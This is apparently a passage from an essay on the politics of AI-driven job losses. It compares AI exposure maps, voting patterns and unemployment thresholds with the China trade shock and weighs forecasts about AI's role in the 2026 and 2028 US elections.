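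The hardware argument is persuasive for the next few years. The argument about interest rates is weaker, because a company that can meet new demand with more software has less reason to hire. EIG concedes that if AI upended the labor market overnight, comparisons with the China shock would be pointless. Its analysis is a good reason to expect a gradual, moderate AI shock to do less harm than Chinese imports did, but it has little bearing on a fast and large one.

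EIG also studied how workers recover, which doesn't show how they vote. A programmer who spends eight months out of work and then finds a similar job may have no lasting loss of earnings, but could still vote differently while unemployed.

### Where exposed workers live and how they vote

Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) reports that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. By comparison, Kamala Harris won only about one in seven counties nationwide. The 62 counties hold three-quarters of the 100 counties' population, according to Lichtenberg's *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (2026).

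The Brookings researchers measured exposure using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. They gave tasks that people hand over completely to Claude twice the weight of tasks that people do with it. Manhattan, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle's King County rank high. Bove (2026) points out in *AI is primarily a blue state problem* that Arizona and Georgia, two swing states that Trump won in 2024, also rank high.

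This is nearly the reverse of the map for earlier automation. Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* found that the congressional districts most exposed to automation were among the most likely to vote Republican. They included rural and small-town districts in Alabama, Indiana and northern Ohio.

EIG found that AI exposure is nearly even across the country. The Brookings map is less even, partly because it counts what people already use AI for, while EIG counted what AI could do. Brookings also mapped counties, which vary more than EIG's commuting zones because those zones combine cities with their suburbs. If both are right, the first job losses would fall mainly on Democratic cities, and later ones could happen almost anywhere.

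Smaller places may suffer more even if big cities are more exposed. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) describes earlier Brookings research that singled out college towns, state capitals and small metropolitan areas, where administrative and clerical jobs make up a large part of the economy. A laid-off university secretary in a small city has few other large employers to try.

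Exposure might also be a poor guide to who loses a job first. In Free Systems, Andrew Hall cites an argument by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that jobs that combine many tasks are harder to automate completely. A lawyer's job could survive the automation of half its tasks, while a simpler job disappears once AI can do its main task. In that case, the losses would fall more on people without degrees than the exposure maps imply.

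These maps alone can't show why people voted as they did. Lichtenberg argues that AI exposure helps explain why candidates endorsed by New York's democratic socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, won congressional primaries there in June 2026. But high rents may also have contributed to those wins, and one city's results can't separate the two. A test would need to compare exposed neighborhoods with less exposed ones that have similar rents, age profiles and past votes. Brookings was more cautious and did not claim that exposure had caused anyone's vote.

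Lichtenberg's idea is still plausible in one respect. Most of the top counties are so Democratic that a frustrated voter there is more likely to choose a different Democrat than a Republican. This happened in majority-minority areas exposed to Chinese imports, where liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones. An early backlash against AI might therefore change what kind of Democrats sit in Congress before it changes which party has control.

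### Whether professionals would be heard sooner

Chakravorti argues that professionals who lose jobs to AI would get attention faster than factory workers did. In the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, he writes that people who lost jobs to NAFTA or China suffered first from the layoff and then "from their invisibility". His index projects that AI will displace 57 percent of writers, 55 percent of computer programmers and 46 percent of web developers. These workers have the skills to publicize their losses. He also points to suburban counties in swing states, such as Bucks County in Pennsylvania and Maricopa County in Arizona, where a few thousand votes can matter nationally.

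Chakravorti writes that the 9.3 million jobs at risk pay $757 billion a year, but *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo 2026) puts the lost income at $200 billion. The higher figure is more believable because it works out to about $81,000 per job, while the lower one works out to $21,500. Chakravorti also says that the seven swing states have one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs. Those states have about 18 percent of the population, so their workers are no more at risk than other Americans, but their votes matter more because of the Electoral College.

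The scores behind the index also measure exposure. They come partly from the same Eloundou ratings that EIG used, according to *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk*, a methodology document from Chakravorti's research center, Digital Planet. EIG and Chakravorti reach nearly opposite conclusions from some of the same evidence, mainly because they assume different things about how many exposed people will lose their jobs and how easily they will find new ones.

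Factory workers were also more visible than Chakravorti suggests. Many members of Congress took their side, but too few districts had suffered enough to give those members a majority.

AI job losses could be spread more evenly across the country than trade losses were, which would change the political pressure they create. Suppose an economic change eliminates 400,000 jobs. If all the losses occur in 40 congressional districts, each loses 10,000 jobs, and 40 members have a strong reason to act, far fewer than the 218 needed to pass a bill in the House. If the same losses are spread evenly over all 435 districts, each loses about 920 jobs, and hardly any member feels much pressure. But if an evenly spread change eliminates 4 million jobs, each district loses about 9,200, and nearly every member faces about as much pressure as the 40 did in the first case.

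Dispersed job losses are harder to organize around at first. Fifty marketing analysts who lose their jobs at 50 companies have no shared workplace or union, though they can find one another online more easily than textile workers could in 1995. But dispersed losses could later produce a much larger coalition, so Congress might seem indifferent to AI layoffs for years and then act quickly.

The people with the best political connections may also have the least need to use them, because they can look for work through former colleagues instead of asking Congress for help. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers highly exposed to AI are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to change jobs.

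That leaves 10.6 million highly exposed workers in other jobs, more than the 6 million whom EIG counts as highly exposed to China. If most professionals find new work, the remaining group could look much more like the workers hurt by trade, with modest savings and few local alternatives. Professionals would probably be heard sooner if they suffered lasting losses, but the evidence so far suggests that clerical workers are more likely to suffer them.

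### A domestic company in China's place

China was a useful target for American politicians because Chinese workers and business owners could not vote in American elections. The leading AI companies that Americans use are mostly American, and so are the employers who buy their products. These companies and employers can lobby and donate to campaigns, and many voters own shares in them through retirement accounts.

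Politicians have tried out several replacements for China as the target of blame. In three accounts, that target is a domestic elite. Chakravorti recommends campaigning against technology companies whose profits go to the rich while ordinary families bear the costs. Perriello describes a deep divide between how "the people and the powerful" think about AI. Hall cites the writer Jasmine Sun's observation that existing hostility to elites is turning into anger at AI billionaires.

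The backlash against trade also had domestic targets, including companies that moved factories to Mexico and politicians who voted for NAFTA, but a politician could attack them and still promise a remedy at the border. With AI, the remedy would have to restrict or tax American companies. Hall expects that mass displacement would bring demands to stop the use of AI in particular industries, require workers' consent before automating jobs, and perhaps intervene directly against the largest AI companies. Americans have supported strong action against domestic companies before, as when the government broke up Standard Oil, so a backlash could happen without a foreign enemy, though it would face stronger opposition at home.

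Data centers are currently the closest AI equivalent to China as a target of political backlash. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, reports that measures to limit them won more than 70 percent of the vote in 30 local contests in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community. The business professor Tamilla Triantoro says in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Data centers are visible and local, as closed factories were, but the people who live near them are seldom those whose jobs AI threatens.

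In the trade debate, rivalry with China was an argument for tariffs, so people who wanted to protect jobs and people who worried about security could support the same policy. With AI, the rivalry is mostly an argument against restrictions, because limits on American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. A senator who wants to be tough on China and protect office workers from AI has to choose between these goals, or at least explain why slowing American companies would not help Chinese ones.

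This conflict could disappear if American employers began using Chinese AI models to replace workers. A politician could then oppose the foreign models without opposing American companies, and the earlier experiments suggest that voters would be more willing to restrict them. But restricting them would protect few jobs if employers switched to an American model.

### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall, who also co-wrote the study of how members of Congress responded to Chinese imports, predicted in Free Systems in May 2026 that a real populist backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public had a clear story that AI was to blame. He calls the two-point threshold arbitrary and says he is speculating, but offers a calculation to support it.

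Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one percentage point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. At that rate, the Republicans would lose about two points if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election. A loss of that size would have defeated Trump in 2024. Hall thinks the party would lose in a landslide if unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession.

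This arithmetic supports a lower threshold. If a party loses one point of the vote and its opponent gains it, the gap changes by two points. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each in 2024 and would have lost the presidency without them, so one additional point of unemployment would have been enough to change the outcome.

Most of the lost votes would have to come from people who still had jobs. If 2 percent of voters lost their jobs and half of them had supported the president's party, their votes could directly reduce the party's share by at most one percentage point. Hall expects the reaction to spread to people who are still employed. He cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that people judge the national economy by what is happening to people like themselves. Someone with a secure job may change their vote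 because their daughter can't find her first job.

A bigger problem, which Hall acknowledges, is that the estimates come from ordinary recessions. In a recession unemployment rises while output falls, so it is hard to tell which of the two voters are punishing. AI could raise both unemployment and output. Suppose that each point of unemployment by itself costs the president's party 0.4 points of the vote, each percent of lost output costs another 0.3 points, and a recession usually brings a 2 percent fall in output for each point of unemployment. The usual relationship is then

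0.4 + (2 × 0.3) = 1 point of the vote for each point of unemployment

If AI raised unemployment by two points and output by 2 percent, the same voters would take 0.8 points from the president's party for the lost jobs and give back 0.6 for the growth, so the party would lose 0.2 points instead of two. These numbers are invented, and the loss would be larger if voters cared mainly about unemployment. Hall expects people to be furious at being shut out of a boom, which could push the loss above two points. The historical estimates can't show which of these outcomes is right. The 2024 election offers a little evidence for the smaller loss. Democrats, who held the White House, did better where AI hiring grew, but unemployment was not rising in those places.

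A national threshold also fits the trade precedent poorly. Even the highest estimate of jobs lost to China, 2.4 million over 12 years, was about 1.6 percent of the labor force. Chinese imports never raised national unemployment by two points, yet they changed politics where job losses were concentrated. If AI displaced many people in a few cities, politics there could change too, even if the national rate barely moved. Falling wages could also cause anger without a rise in unemployment.

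Unemployment has moved away from Hall's threshold since he wrote. Economists surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab expected it to rise from 4.2 percent to about 4.4 percent by the end of 2026, but it was 4.0 percent in November. A two-point rise would put about 3.4 million more people out of work, roughly 24 times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of the year. Hall also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists, on average, expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030, right at his threshold, even if AI advanced rapidly.

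But voters have already restricted data centers while unemployment was low. Hall's definition of backlash includes demands for restrictive policy, so part of the backlash has arrived early, though probably more over local costs than over jobs. His forecast is therefore holding up as a prediction about layoffs, but opposition to AI can begin before they happen.

### Forecasts for 2028

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, which has the same title as the earlier Foreign Affairs essay, McGuire (2026) makes the bolder prediction that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, admits that this will seem absurd to most Americans, since AI was "a total nonfactor" in 2024.

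His main argument is that AI is improving quickly. He cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double eight more times by the 2028 election, making the models about 250 times as capable. Unlike Hall, he bases his forecast on more than job losses. He also expects voters to worry about hacking, engineered viruses, government surveillance and AI weapons, so the forecast could come true even if unemployment stayed low.

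A 250-fold increase in a measure of AI capability would not cause 250 times as much disruption, because companies need time to change how they work. McGuire is probably right that public concern about AI will grow, but it would have to overtake concern about issues that affect nearly everyone every week.

In October 2026, 35 percent of Americans said AI was among the most important issues for their vote, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by EconoTimes. More named the economy (85 percent), the cost of living (84), health care (69) and the Iran war (64). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war were also at the top of Gallup's survey that month. In the election, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

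AI had still become much more prominent than in 2024, when it was, in McGuire's word, a "nonfactor." In the spring, only 6 percent of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI and data centers would be among voters' three most important issues. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reports that by late October, Democrats were spending $4 million on advertisements to test whether anxiety about AI could help them in House races. That is a small sum for a national party, which suggests that the campaigns were still unsure whether the issue would help them.

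Chakravorti made the most immediate forecast, that workers in the wired belt could turn out in large numbers in the 2026 midterms and be decisive by 2028. He told Angelo that the threat of losing a job should be enough to make people act. No study has yet compared turnout in more and less exposed suburbs, so his forecast for 2026 is unproven. The polls give little reason to think that AI was those voters' main concern.

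Polls that rank issues may also be a poor test of McGuire's prediction. An insurance clerk who loses her job to software, or a parent worried about a son's first job, might name the economy or the cost of living as the top concern. AI could therefore influence the 2028 election a great deal without reaching the top of those polls.
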